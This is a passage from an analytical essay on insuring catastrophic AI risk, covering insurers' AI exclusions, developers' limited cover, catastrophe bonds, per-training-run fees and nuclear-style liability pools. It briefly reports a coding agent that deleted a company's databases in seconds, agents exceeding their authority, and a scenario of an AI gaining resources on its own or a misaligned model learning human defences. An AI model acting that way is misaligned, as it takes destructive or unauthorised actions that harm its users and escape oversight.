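| Capital beyond expected claims | About $26 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | About $2 million | About $790 million |
| Premium per business | About $10,200 | About $89,000 |

A business would pay nearly nine times as much for the same expected payout, and most would not buy the cover. The capital rule can also leave an insurer unprepared, because it only requires capital for losses up to the worst year in 200. If the shared fault had a 0.1% chance of appearing each year, an insurer that held only the required capital would hold none for a $10 billion loss. Excluding the shared fault avoids both problems, and the insurer doesn't have to estimate how likely the fault is.

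The second portfolio is fairly close to the actual market, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of the models that businesses pay to use through APIs. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty AI agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. He said in the same interview that it could not absorb 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. At $400 million each, 1,000 claims would cost $400 billion.

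Misuse can be correlated too. Once an attacker finds a way around a model's safeguards, others can use the same method until the developer blocks it.

### How the exclusions spread

In 2025, the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced an AI exclusion it called "absolute". That July, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, published forms that let any insurer exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A second form excludes only personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to harm from products and finished work. The forms took effect in January 2026.

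In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. AIG said of the exclusions that it had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Approval would let it use them later. State regulators approved more than 80% of requests for such exclusions from a group of insurers that included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

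By mid-2026 a figure of 2,369 AI exclusions was circulating, which Bloomberg Law describes as the number insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, attributes the count to the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, which found 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, and they covered several kinds of business policy. Because the records are counted by state, an insurer that files the same form in ten states can add ten records.

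An insurer can file an exclusion and never attach it to a policy, so these figures don't measure how many customers have lost cover. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the forms but told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer quoted in the same article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back because a policy with a sweeping exclusion is harder to sell.

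### What one clause removes

Berkley wrote its AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals accused of mistakes, and people who manage employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text. The exclusion removes coverage for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" a list that begins with "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". It applies to AI used "by any person or entity".

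The word "alleged" lets the insurer refuse a claim that merely accuses someone of using AI. "Arising out of" is also broad. Bloomberg Law explains that an exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI may reach losses with only an incidental connection to it, while an exclusion of claims "for" a certain loss is narrower. Rosanes writes that a contractor who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional building job could have a later claim excluded under the similar wording in ISO's broadest form.

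Berkley's clause applies to AI use by "any person or entity", which includes criminals, and it specifically lists a company's failure to detect content that a third party created with AI. If a fraudster cloned an executive's voice to steal money from the hospital network, and someone then sued the directors for weak controls, the directors' insurer could refuse to pay. The clause would leave a victim of downstream misuse without cover, even though the victim had used no AI.

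The word "development" alone would exclude almost every claim connected with a developer's models. Another paragraph excludes claims over a company's statements about AI. If Anthropic's directors had a policy with this clause, it would not cover a suit alleging that the risk factors in the registration statement were misleading.

Courts may interpret the clause more narrowly than Berkley hopes. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* points out that courts read ambiguous wording against the insurer, and that a definition broad enough to include predictive text can be challenged as ambiguous. ISO's definition has a similar weakness. It covers any trained system with "the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents.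 Trout and colleagues object that this groups programs that draft text with agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

### Cover for businesses that use AI

Most AI exclusions apply to businesses that use AI, such as a contractor with an estimating tool or an airline with a chatbot. The mistakes these businesses make with AI are numerous but mostly small, so the exclusions are weak evidence of how insurers view the risk of a biological attack. Reports that insurers are "excluding AI" often group these businesses with AI developers, which face much larger claims and have far fewer options for cover.

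Insurers still cover many of the losses that businesses suffer from AI. General liability, professional and property policies without an AI exclusion pay out as they did before. Cyber insurers have also added wording that confirms their cover, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Under that wording, a security failure still counts if AI caused it, and the policy can cover fraudulent transfers made on instructions from a faked voice or video. Insurers therefore cover some downstream misuse, but the potential victims pay the premiums.

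The hospital network could still have a gap between its policies. Cyber insurance usually excludes injuries and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, which draws on a CNBC report. If the network's general liability policy also excluded injuries arising out of generative AI, the cyber policy might pay to restore the records while neither policy paid for a patient's injuries. The network would then have to rely on its malpractice insurance, if that had no AI exclusion.

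The developer could still have to pay some of the cost. An insurer that pays a victim can usually take over the victim's right to sue whoever caused the loss. A cyber insurer has better lawyers than most hospitals and may have paid many victims of the same attack, so it could pursue the developer harder than a hospital would. It would still have to prove the developer liable, and any liability cap in the hospital's contract with the developer would normally apply to the insurer too.

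### What cover developers have

Brokers say the biggest developers hold the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). If a developer's general liability policy contained the CG 40 47 exclusion, it would still cover a visitor's fall in the lobby but not a death that the developer's chatbot contributed to.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had $300 million of cover for AI risks, but another person put the amount significantly lower, according to a Reuters summary of the report (Dey, 2025). Even $300 million was only about 0.5% of the roughly $60 billion that OpenAI had raised from investors, according to The Decoder. Kalinich, whose company had been OpenAI's broker, said that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models.

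OpenAI therefore considered setting aside investors' money for claims, possibly in a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Anthropic was already using some of its own funds for settlements. A captive can ensure that money is available for claims, but it doesn't move the loss to anyone else unless it buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Without reinsurance, losing a $1 billion case would cost OpenAI's shareholders $1 billion whether or not it had a captive. The captive's premium would also be OpenAI's own estimate of its risk, so outside investors would learn little from it.

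Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic incident, as quoted by the National Law Review. More capital would solve a shortage of capacity, meaning the money to pay claims, but it wouldn't give insurers the expertise to judge what to charge.

Anthropic had legal reasons to err on the side of warning, but people who sell insurance agree that too little cover is available. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the largest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Testudo would profit from a belief that AI cover is scarce, but the gap between $300 million and potential liabilities of tens of billions is too wide for his claim to be only a sales pitch.

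Insurers are also selling policies to the major developers as a way to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk. A developer with more than $100 billion in cash might buy a $50 million policy for this reason, even though it doesn't need one to pay its bills. Insurers often base these policies on simulated tests of how frequently a model makes mistakes, such as a chatbot giving wrong answers. These tests would be much less useful for judging whether a determined attacker could get help with a weapon.

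### What the new AI policies pay for

Affirmative cover is insurance that explicitly covers a named risk. For AI, insurers sell it as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate policy. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Start-ups including Armilla, Corgi and Embroker also sell separate policies. Limits across this market range from $2 million to $50 million, and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS.

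If a $50 million policy cost $400,000 a year, the insurer could break even on claims only if the chance of a full payout was no more than 0.8% a year. That premium would be a real price for AI errors, but it would not reflect catastrophe losses above $50 million.

The insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses from January 2027. It would cover agents that exceed their authority, act without the required approval or expose data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. It could also cover bodily injury claims and the hijacking of a customer's AI account by criminals. The cover for agents' actions would fill a gap, because cyber policies generally assume that an intruder has broken in. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent used valid credentials to delete the databases of the software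 company PocketOS in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine warns that such an accident might not count as an insured event under ordinary cyber wording.

The conditions limit the new cover considerably. Some policies pay only if the customer uses a "declared and scheduled" model for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law, so a customer that switches models may lose its cover. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most large language models, since Anthropic told investors that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

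AI cover added to an existing policy often has its own low limit. A business with $5 million of cyber cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim. QBE will pay fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy limit, or $250,000 on a $10 million policy.

Insurers are also wary of correlated losses. Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers at once, Tom's Hardware reported. Trout and colleagues recommend that for now insurers also exclude losses that start with a fault in the underlying model. They acknowledge that this will be hard to enforce, because without detailed logs from the customer, an adjuster may be unable to tell whether the model or the customer's set-up caused a mistake. With both exclusions, a business would be covered for its own misconfigured agent but not for a fault at Anthropic or OpenAI that hit thousands of businesses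 on the same day.

How much an insurer pays can depend on whether similar errors count as one event or many. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same bad advice and each loses $20,000. For each event, the company pays the first $25,000 and its insurer then pays up to $5 million. The insurer pays the full $5 million if the mistakes count as one event, but nothing if they count as 1,000, because each loss is below $25,000. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should specify in advance whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

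### How much could private insurers absorb?

Trout and colleagues think a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. They expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, such as an AI-enabled biological attack. They also think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

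These judgements come from people who know the industry, some of whom have a stake in it. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops a safety standard for AI agents and would gain if insurers required one. The co-authors include employees of Aon, QBE, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim.

Private insurers could easily cover the $2 billion hospital attack, but not the $3 trillion catastrophe in the second section, where a $30 billion payout would cover only 1% of the damage. That payout would be 100 times the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had. Much of the difference is money that insurers would pay to victims under the victims' own property, cyber and health policies, so the industry could pay tens of billions for an AI catastrophe while the developer's insurers paid $300 million.

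Insurers usually manage risk by selling more policies, but this can also fail when losses are very large. More policies help when losses are independent, because each one makes total claims more predictable relative to premiums. But if a single event could cost more than all the premiums together, each new policy exposed to it adds more to the possible loss than to the money available to pay for it.

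### Too dangerous, or not yet assessed?

An exclusion could mean that insurers have assessed the risk and found it too high to cover at any premium customers would pay, or that they have chosen not to assess it. An insurer that had assessed the risk could name a premium, however high, and would offer better terms to customers with better safeguards, while one that hadn't would exclude everyone on the same terms.

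Most of the evidence on ordinary business policies suggests that insurers haven't assessed AI risk carefully. The standard forms treat careful and careless users alike, and AIG sought approval for exclusions it didn't plan to use. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate Deloitte survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. According to S&P Global, Lewin-Smith believes many insurers don't know that they could have to pay for injuries connected with AI.

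Mosaic covers certain software with AI features but refuses risks from large language models, which one of its managers called "too much of a black box". It evidently examined the technology closely enough to decide that it couldn't estimate the losses. Lam of Verisk gives a more practical reason for exclusions. He told Insurance Journal that without them, underwriters might refuse a customer altogether. For example, an insurer can exclude AI from a builder's policy just so it can keep covering falls and fires at the usual price.

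Cyber insurance provides an earlier case to compare with AI. Older policies covered many cyberattacks without mentioning them, because insurers hadn't thought to exclude them. In 2017 an attack called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russia, disabled thousands of computers at the drug maker Merck. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. Meanwhile, insurers were removing cyber risk from general policies and selling cover for it separately. Specialist insurers learned to ask customers about passwords and backups, and gave better terms to those with good answers.

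When general insurers first excluded cyber risk, they mostly left specialists to assess it, and those specialists later priced ordinary attacks. The early exclusions therefore didn't show that hacking was uninsurable. The same could happen with everyday AI errors, although replacement cover is less available this time. Businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when ISO excluded cyber risk, whereas Trades Coverage found no state-approved policy that replaces the AI cover contractors are losing, Rosanes reports.

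But insurers have kept their exclusions for the largest cyber risks, including warlike acts, attacks by states and failures of critical infrastructure. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude at least the most damaging state-backed attacks. Specialists had plenty of claims data by then, but one such attack could still cause losses for many policyholders at once. If AI insurance develops in the same way, insurers will learn to price losses from a chatbot's bad advice but will continue to exclude a state-backed attack that uses a model against a country's power grid.

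Even if insurers covered frontier developers, they would also learn slowly from claims, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Cyber insurers had thousands of customers to learn from. Insurers exclude catastrophe for a somewhat different reason. They know that one event could produce more claims than they could pay, which is reason enough to exclude it without estimating its probability. A developer that halved the chance of a catastrophe would therefore face the same exclusion.

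## How could a price be put on catastrophic AI risk?

Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate what insurance against an AI catastrophe should cost, which can't be inferred from insurers' exclusions. Underwriters could estimate the losses in written disaster scenarios. Developers could sell catastrophe bonds, pay the government a fee for each powerful model they train, or be required to buy insurance, as nuclear operators are.

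No such bond, pool or mandate appears to have existed for frontier AI by late 2026. In January, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) described AI catastrophe bonds as something developers could issue in future. Anthropic's October warning about uninsurable catastrophes suggests this had not changed. The US government shares the cost of terrorism with insurers, and that programme might help pay for losses from a terrorist attack that AI made possible. But the money would go to the victims' insurers, and the programme charges AI developers nothing.

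### Estimating disasters that have not happened

Officials in the terrorism programme already ask insurers about imaginary events. In one exercise, they described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. Each insurer had to estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical bills. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes running such exercises repeatedly for frontier AI.

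Disasters that nobody has thought of are a particular worry. A company testing a new drug knows that the drug might damage the liver and has to find out how often that happens. AI analysts have no full list of what could go wrong, and people tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened.

Each round of the proposed exercise has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a public body, writes a detailed scenario. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway.
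2. Underwriters estimate the chance of the event over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines both sets of estimates into a total expected loss.
5. It publishes the scenario and the new total.
6. It writes another scenario, and the process starts again.

The paper gives no probability or dollar figure for any AI disaster. Its main result is a formula for how much an analyst who skips the exercise would miss on average:

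missed loss = (1 − π) × p × L

Here p is the yearly probability of an imagined disaster, L is the loss it would cause, and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. Suppose the underwriters estimate a 0.5% yearly chance of a $40 billion attack on a power grid and a 0.1% yearly chance of a $300 billion epidemic. The expected losses are $200 million and $300 million a year, or $500 million in total. An analyst with a 40% chance of thinking of each disaster would miss, on average, 60% of that total, or $300 million a year.

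The formula treats the underwriters' estimates as correct on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which make the total less precise but don't bias it. But if all the underwriters exaggerate in the same way, the analyst who skipped the exercise could be closer to the truth. The proposal is meant to prevent this by having different people write the scenarios and estimate the probabilities, so that an underwriter can judge a frightening scenario nearly impossible.

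The agency also has to avoid counting the same danger twice, since ten versions of one power-grid attack don't make it ten times as likely. If it published every scenario, criminals could copy the ideas and a misaligned model could learn which actions people are prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some private.

### No loss history and little agreement

Insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to estimate losses, but an AI exercise would also need probabilities, which are harder to estimate without past claims. The usual reply is that insurers have priced new risks before. Trout reviewed their record and found that they did fairly well with dangers they had recognised. Life insurers model pandemics and coped reasonably well with COVID-19, while many property insurers lost heavily because they hadn't realised they were exposed to it. Cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of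 their premiums in claims in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack.

This record supports the use of written scenarios, since people have to recognise a danger before they can price it. It is weaker evidence that insurers can price the worst AI disasters, because cyber insurers stayed profitable partly by limiting or excluding cover for the largest attacks. Their results mostly show that they could price the losses they agreed to cover.

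Experts may also disagree by orders of magnitude. If three underwriters put the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, the average is 0.37%, which gives an expected loss of $370 million a year. The median is 0.1%, which gives $100 million. Using the average instead of the median therefore raises the price almost fourfold.

Competition makes this worse, because the insurer that offers the lowest price is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. Economists call this the winner's curse. Trout (2024) writes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers add a charge for uncertainty, probably to protect themselves from the winner's curse. Trout also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, which would make their own estimates a poor basis for a price.

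### Following the money in a catastrophe bond

Buyers of a catastrophe bond earn a high yield but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A bond covering AI catastrophes would therefore be priced by people who stand to lose money if they are wrong about the risk.

The developer would set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to issue the bond. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle puts their money into safe assets such as government bills. Each year the developer pays the vehicle a charge, like an insurance premium, and the vehicle passes it on to investors along with the interest from the safe assets. If no disaster happens before the bond matures, investors get their money back. If one does, the vehicle uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage.

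Consider a $500 million bond with a 1% chance each year of a disaster that wipes out the investors' money. The expected loss is 1 percentage point. On top of that, AI Frontiers suggests, investors in an AI bond would want a premium of four to six times the expected loss, because the risk is new and hard to model. For existing catastrophe bonds, the multiple has been roughly two to five. With a multiple of five and an assumed safe interest rate of 4%, the price would be:

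| Part of the yield | Percentage points | Dollars a year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interest rate | 4 | $20 million | The safe assets |
| Expected loss | 1 | $5 million | The developer |
| Premium for uncertainty | 5 | $25 million | The developer |
| Total | 10 | $50 million | |

An outsider could use this price to estimate the yearly chance of a disaster. The developer pays 6 points above the safe rate. If investors demanded a premium of twice the expected loss, on top of the expected loss itself, those 6 points would imply a chance of 2%. If the premium were six times the expected loss, the chance would be about 0.9%. Investors could all be wrong, but a lender or shareholder would have a figure to compare with their own.

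Like the premium on a policy with a limit, this price would be a poor measure of how bad the disaster might be, and it would also leave out extinction.

Investors might demand a higher yield on AI bonds than on hurricane bonds because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against those shares. They would want the bond's yield to cover the cost of this protection.

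The sums might also be too small to influence a developer. In AI Frontiers' example, five developers each pay about $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover if the trigger had a 2% yearly chance. An independent index would raise or lower each developer's payments to reward safety. If each developer had $100 million of cover, and a careful one paid 5% of that a year while a careless one paid 9%, the difference would be $4 million a year. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every half-hour in the third quarter of 2026.

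AI Frontiers responds that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made cover a condition of a licence. Even at $5 billion, the same difference in rates would cost each of the five careless developers only $40 million more a year. The audits investors would require might do more good than the difference in price, because they would reveal safety information that other financiers could use.

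AI Frontiers argues that investors' refusal to buy the bonds at a plausible price would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. The refusal could also mean that investors didn't understand what they were being asked to insure.

### Deciding when the bond pays

The contract has to define a trigger, the event that makes investors lose their money. A court award is an accurate trigger but a slow one. If the hospital network in the first section took six years to win its case, a three-year bond would mature long before the award, and investors would get their money back unless the contract held it until the lawsuit ended.

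Tying payouts to a fixed measurement makes them quicker. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. But a measurement can miss the harm it is meant to represent. Pandemic bonds that the World Bank sold in 2017 did not pay out for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, because too few people died in a second country. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike failure as a similar warning that fixed triggers may not match actual losses.

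Misuse is particularly hard to cover with a bond that pays when a predefined event occurs. A bond that pays when an attack closes 100 hospitals for three days would pay nothing for an attack that closes 60 hospitals for two weeks, or for thousands of small frauds. Investigators may also need months to establish which model an attacker used, and a developer facing $2 billion in claims might rather forgo a $500 million payout than confirm that its model was involved.

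A trigger based on industry-wide AI losses would avoid the question of which developer was responsible. But someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused, and a careful developer would share the cost of a careless one's accident. AI Frontiers also considers a combination in which a technical failure freezes the investors' money and a court later decides whether to release it. This would reduce mistaken payouts, but investors would charge for the years their money was frozen.

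A different proposal would let each developer write its own trigger, because no regulator can list every way AI might go wrong. Independent auditors would rate the developer's controls and the credibility of the trigger. Supporters expect investors to demand a higher yield if the trigger is vague or too narrow.

Investors would probably demand a higher yield for a vague trigger, because they can't tell when they would lose their money. But a narrow trigger makes the bond safer for them, so they should accept a lower yield. A developer could issue a bond that pays out only if an attack kills 10,000 people and a court blames its model alone. Such a bond would hardly ever pay out, and its low yield could make a dangerous developer look safe. Regulators could prevent this by setting a standard trigger, which would also let investors compare developers, but the list of dangers it covers would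 again go out of date.

### A fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part and pay an indemnity fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and a regular survey of experts would supply the probabilities.

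The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but have a reason to understate the danger. To encourage honesty, the survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It asks each expert for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

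Suppose 30% of experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1%, while the group predicted that only 15% would say so. Those experts score ln(2), or about 0.69. The other 70% score about −0.19, because the group had predicted 85%. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts, provided they believe most others are also honest.

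A developer might still lie if a lower fee was worth more than the reward. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, and have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. The government would reward whistleblowers and fine developers that coordinated their answers. A developer's answers could still affect its rivals' fees, so it might be tempted to exaggerate the danger of their models.

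The deeper problem is that experts can still be wrong, even though the method rewards honesty and effort. For the $3 trillion catastrophe from the second section, the fee would be $30 million if experts think a training run adds 0.001 percentage points to its probability, and $3 billion if they think it adds 0.1 points. Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing. Supporters of the scheme can reply that developers currently pay no fee for this risk, so even a rough estimate would be an improvement.

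The fee could include damage that developers could never pay for, which would address the judgment-proof problem described earlier. Unlike a catastrophe bond or ordinary insurance, it could even include the risk of extinction, because the government would collect the money beforehand. In effect, the fee would be a tax on the danger a developer creates for everyone else.

A badly designed fee would not reward safety, though. The US government once charged nuclear operators for indemnity at a fixed rate per unit of each plant's maximum power, so an operator couldn't reduce the charge by running its plant more carefully. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which would have the same flaw unless the experts also took each developer's safeguards into account.

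Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If a single developer gives $4 million, the project gets no public money. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The scheme would have to prevent developers from trading contributions just to collect the public money.

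The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts charge developers for uninsurable risks. If a small accident showed that a developer had risked a much larger one, a court would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. For example, an accident that revealed a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss would add $100 million to the damages. Trout objects that courts would estimate such chances inconsistently, that the approach might be unconstitutional, and that developers might find it safer to spend on lawyers than on precautions.

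### How nuclear operators share the cost

The US Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because one accident could produce claims larger than they could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability, and the government initially provided much of the cover. Operators have since replaced most of the government's share with a promise to pay for one another's accidents.

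| Part of the loss | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second layer | The owners of all US reactors, after the accident | $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Anything above the cap | Victims, unless Congress provides more | The rest |

European countries also cover nuclear accidents in layers. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national cover and €300 million backed jointly by several states. The main concern the paper raises about copying this for AI is that people might disagree over what counts as an AI incident. A chatbot's contribution to a crime, for example, is harder to recognise than a radiation leak.

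Trout wants developers to have strict (no-fault) and exclusive liability for the most serious AI accidents and near-accidents. Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only from the developer, so an insurer wouldn't also face claims for the same event from the developer's suppliers and customers. This would let insurers offer developers more cover, but business customers would have less reason to use a model carefully.

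Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for damage above it. The two layers cover about $15.5 billion. If a reactor had a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, its operator would avoid an expected cost of roughly $1.8 million a year. If the chance were 1 in a million, the subsidy would be about $180,000. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about the size of the subsidy. Kierans and colleagues note that the law sets the cap at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which may be far below the cost of a serious accident.

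Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A cap well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make more money available to victims than unlimited liability would. Trout also doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful.

That argument was stronger in 2024, when $200 billion was more than OpenAI or Anthropic was worth. Anthropic's offering price has since valued it at about $1.5 trillion. For the $1 trillion developer in the second section, a $200 billion cap would reduce the shareholders' expected loss from $5 billion a year to $1 billion. The $4 billion safety programme that halved the risk would then be worth $500 million a year to them, instead of $2.5 billion. A cap meant to make the risk insurable would therefore weaken the incentive to reduce it, unless the cap rose with the value of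 the developers.

Shared payments would also be riskier for AI than for nuclear power, because the cost of a nuclear accident can be spread over about 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Those companies' payments, like Broadcom's guarantee, would be least reliable in a disaster that affected the whole industry.

### When insurance makes a developer safer

Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer prevents more losses than moral hazard causes. Trout thinks an insurer would try hardest to prevent losses if it covered only a few developers, had a lot to lose on each, and had no competitors that could benefit from its safety research without paying for it.

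An insurer's incentive to prevent accidents also depends on the liability rules. Because courts judge negligence partly by industry practice, an insurer that covered every developer could keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low. Under strict liability, it would save money only by preventing accidents or defeating claims on other grounds.

Trout warns against a law that merely requires many AI companies to carry about $100 million of general cover. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Trout would instead require the few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a strong financial rating and could not be the developer's own captive.

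Private insurers probably wouldn't sell that much. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that cover much beyond $500 million would probably be unavailable. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. If insurers expected to pay out half of their AI premiums, as they might in an ordinary line of business, the 6% to 10% price would imply a 3% to 5% yearly chance of a full payout. With an uncertainty premium like the one in the bond example, the implied chance would be 1% to 1.7%. The AI prices are what insurers might charge under a mandate, and nobody has yet bought such a policy.

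Developers could fill the gap by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear operators have one, and it requires its members to join an industry body that inspects their plants. That body once told a utility's board about warnings its managers had ignored, which led to the removal of two top executives. If AI developers refused to cooperate, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, though Trout expects this would cost more.

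The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, since cyber insurers have struggled to make similar distinctions. Trout replies that an insurer can require specific precautions even if it can't calculate how much each one reduces the risk. Cyber insurers already refuse customers that protect their accounts with only a password. A premium based only on a developer's size could also discourage it from releasing models too widely or too quickly.

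The premium alone would probably not have much effect on the richest developers. At the prices insurers suggested, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and $200 million is about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Under a mandate, an insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover, because a developer without it could not legally train or sell a frontier model. It would be awkward for a mutual to hold that power, since its owners would be deciding whether a competitor could stay in business.

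## What makes a risk visible to financiers?

A law requiring developers to insure against catastrophe would force insurers to price that risk. Without such a law, financiers have to think of the risk themselves, and if a share price doesn't react to safety news, observers can't tell from it whether they have. Economists have several theories about what people notice when they value an investment, and older industries have longer records of when financiers began to charge for harm to outsiders.

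### Payoffs that stand out

Salience is how readily a risk attracts a decision-maker's attention, apart from its size. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, proposed that people who compare gambles notice the outcomes that stand out and give them too much weight. The same economists applied the idea to shares in *Salience and Asset Prices* (2013). An outcome stands out if the share then pays much more or much less than the average investment. They suggest this measure:

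salience = |x − m| / (x + m)

Here x is what the share pays and m is what the average investment pays in the same circumstances. The score is 0 when the two are equal and 1 when the share pays nothing but the average investment pays something.

Suppose the average investment pays $100 whatever happens. A developer's share has a 10% chance of paying $400, a 30% chance of paying $100 and a 60% chance of paying $50. It pays $100 on average, so a buyer who weighted the outcomes by their probabilities and didn't mind risk would pay $100. The $400 outcome has a salience score of 0.6, while the $50 outcome has a score of only 0.33. If investors reduce an outcome's weight by 30% for each step down the salience ranking, they will pay about $113.50. Bordalo and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why the shares of fast-growing companies tend to be overpriced, since investors focus on the chance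 of owning the next Google and give too little weight to the more likely disappointment.

The theory allows that investors will notice some disasters. A share that pays nothing while the market still pays scores 1, higher than any gain can score. Investors who had a company-ending catastrophe in mind would therefore charge too much for it. The economists explain the low share prices of struggling companies the same way, since the possibility of bankruptcy stands out to investors.

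Smaller losses attract less attention. If an accident cut the developer's payoff from $100 to $70, the outcome would score only 0.18. Extinction would score zero because neither the share nor the market would pay anything.

What investors notice also changes with prospects. When prospects are good, they focus on how much more a risky share could gain than a safe investment, and they overreact to news about the gain and underreact to news about the loss. When prospects worsen, they focus on the possible loss instead. Investors could therefore start demanding a higher return for a developer's risks after its sales fall, even if its models were no more dangerous than before.

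### Risks that investors leave out

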